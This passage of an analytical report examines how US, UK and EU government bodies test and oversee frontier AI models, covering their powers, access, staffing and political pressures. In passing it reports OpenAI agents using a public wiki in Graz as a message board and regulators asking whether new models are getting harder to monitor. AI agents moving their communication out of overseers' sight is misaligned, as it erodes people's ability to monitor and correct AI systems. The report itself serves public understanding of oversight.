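CAISI has even less protection, because no statute makes it permanent. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that Fall resigned in July 2026 after three months and that the head of NIST took over as acting director. By November the center had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the administration would alter or bury findings that the industry disliked. Others thought that closer contact with the president could bring the center more influence and money.

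The new reporting arrangement probably did not cause publication to stop, because members of Congress were already asking about the missing reports in August. Earlier political pressure could be the cause, but so could the director's departure or a shift towards classified work.

British experience suggests that testers can be close to a country's leader without being silenced. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister, and the institute advertises its "direct lines to No. 10" to job applicants. It still published unflattering test results for GPT-6 Astra. But AISI mostly tests foreign companies' products, so its findings are less likely to embarrass a leading British company, whereas CAISI's findings about Anthropic or OpenAI could hurt companies that the US government is promoting abroad.

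### What each body can do with a bad finding

| Body | What it can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| US inspector general | Recommend changes and report to the agency head and Congress | Make the agency accept the recommendations |
| AISI | Warn the developer and British security agencies, and publish | Delay or stop a model |
| CAISI | Warn the developer and other US agencies, and publish | Delay or stop a model itself, though its parent department can impose export controls |
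| European Commission | Require changes, impose fines, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU | Retrieve copies of an open model that people have already downloaded |

Bodies with no power over a developer can still get it to improve its safeguards. Anthropic, for example, changed its safeguards after government testers found weaknesses in them. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's attacks on AI systems, told The New York Times that when his team reports a problem, companies "try to fix it, report something back to us". Developers benefit from such fixes and can often make them without changing their launch plans.

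Delaying or cancelling a launch costs a company much more, and neither institute is publicly known to have caused a company to do either. AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. If developers had withheld models because of such findings, few of those models would be on sale. Developers may have fixed some gaps before release, and others may have been too small to justify a delay. AISI keeps much of its research private, so the public often cannot tell which gaps were fixed and which were considered minor.

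The Commission could in principle force a delay. On 11 September 2026, after a series of incidents involving AI agents, its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before. A threat may influence a company even if the Commission never carries it out, but there is no public sign yet that this one changed a release.

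Even a recall has limits once a model's weights can be downloaded. In July the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, an open model that developers ranked above OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 on a blind coding leaderboard. The Commission could act against Moonshot or companies that offer the model in Europe, but people who had already downloaded the weights could keep using them.

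The response to the Hugging Face breach is the closest example of regulators knowing about a serious problem and achieving nothing. By early December the Commission had received OpenAI's answers to its questions but had not opened a formal investigation, fined anyone or required a change. Progress has been slow, though an investigation may still follow.

A lack of staff may not be the reason. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, summarises New York Times reporting that shortages of staff and money had hampered enforcement of the Act. But the same reporting placed the breach in a "murky area" because the Act has a disputed exemption for testing. If that exemption applies, hiring more evaluators would not give the Commission the authority to act. The New York police's inspector general is a clearer example of a body that knew what was wrong but lacked authority. The police rejected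 14 of the inspector general's 15 recommendations and carried out several of those only after the law changed.

### How the shortages affect one another

A body without experts may not know what to ask for. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November about signs that new models were becoming technically harder to monitor. Officials who did not follow the research would probably not have thought to ask this, which offers some support for the idea. Nobody has compared the requests of expert and inexpert bodies, so the size of the effect is unknown.

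Knowing what to ask for is also of limited use if the developer can refuse. AISI's researchers are among the most skilled in any government, but they do not receive information about how companies train the leading models.

It is harder to tell how much technical skill helps a government body get access from developers. In April 2026 AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing. The AI Office and its outside evaluators struggled to get it. AISI has more technical staff, which fits Narayan's view that capability brings access. But AISI is also not a regulator, which may have mattered as much.

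The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access to Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra by 10 September and was testing both, according to Cornelißen. ENISA is not a specialist evaluator of frontier models, which suggests that access depends on a body's role as well as its skill. But the AI Office's powers had come into force by then, so developers may have cooperated with ENISA partly to avoid a formal demand from the AI Office.

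Access can also help a government recruit skilled staff. AISI's job advertisement lists "pre-release access to multiple frontier models" as a benefit. Researchers who want to study the newest systems have less reason to work for a government that cannot obtain them. It is unknown whether AISI lost any staff or applicants because it lost access to Mythos 5.1 in September.

There is better evidence that bodies wait for answers when they cannot impose penalties. New York's task force went almost 11 months without learning of a single system. In Europe, Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead member on AI, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach "from a corporate blog". The Commission could not yet fine developers at the time. OpenAI and Anthropic later answered formal requests from the Commission, which had found their voluntary documents insufficient. The pattern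 is consistent, although these bodies differed in much more than their power to punish.

Penalties do not always make a company report quickly. On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Its leaders had reportedly known for weeks, although the AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". OpenAI filed a report, but the Commission would not say when it arrived. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI broke the rule or just told the public later than it told the regulator.

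A power to demand answers also does little good if nobody can check them. In an open letter, Pour Demain and other groups point out that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about test results and the use of computing power. Even after the documents arrive, lack of skill can be the main limit on this kind of work. In METR's review of Anthropic's case for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, it took experienced evaluators to notice that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no".

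The last link in the argument, that testers who depend on a company's goodwill write softer reports, is mostly conjecture. Testers that need a company's permission have an obvious reason to avoid embarrassing it, and METR has acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access. But AISI depends on OpenAI's consent and still criticised GPT-6 Astra. CAISI's silence is also inconclusive, because the center depends on the White House as well as on developers. Testing the link would require comparing CAISI's private findings with what it published, which a congressional committee or an inspector general might be able to do.

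### Do these shortages come first?

Until August 2026, the AI Office could not compel developers to provide a model, so extra evaluators would have had little to evaluate if companies kept refusing. It has since had a legal right to request access but has apparently not used it. Staff may now be the main constraint, as the members of Parliament who wrote in May would expect. Axel Voss, one of those members, has also blamed the Commission's working methods, which he considers unsuited to such a fast-changing technology.

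Political caution is another possible explanation. According to The New York Times, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and her colleagues had not decided by late September whether to step up regulation, given the economic and geopolitical risks. A larger safety unit would not remove those risks.

The posts planned for 2027 offer a way to tell these explanations apart. If the office begins to evaluate models soon after the new staff arrive, while its legal powers and political instructions stay the same, a staff shortage was probably holding it back. If it has 111 people and still only sends letters, caution or doubt about the testing exemption is the more likely cause.
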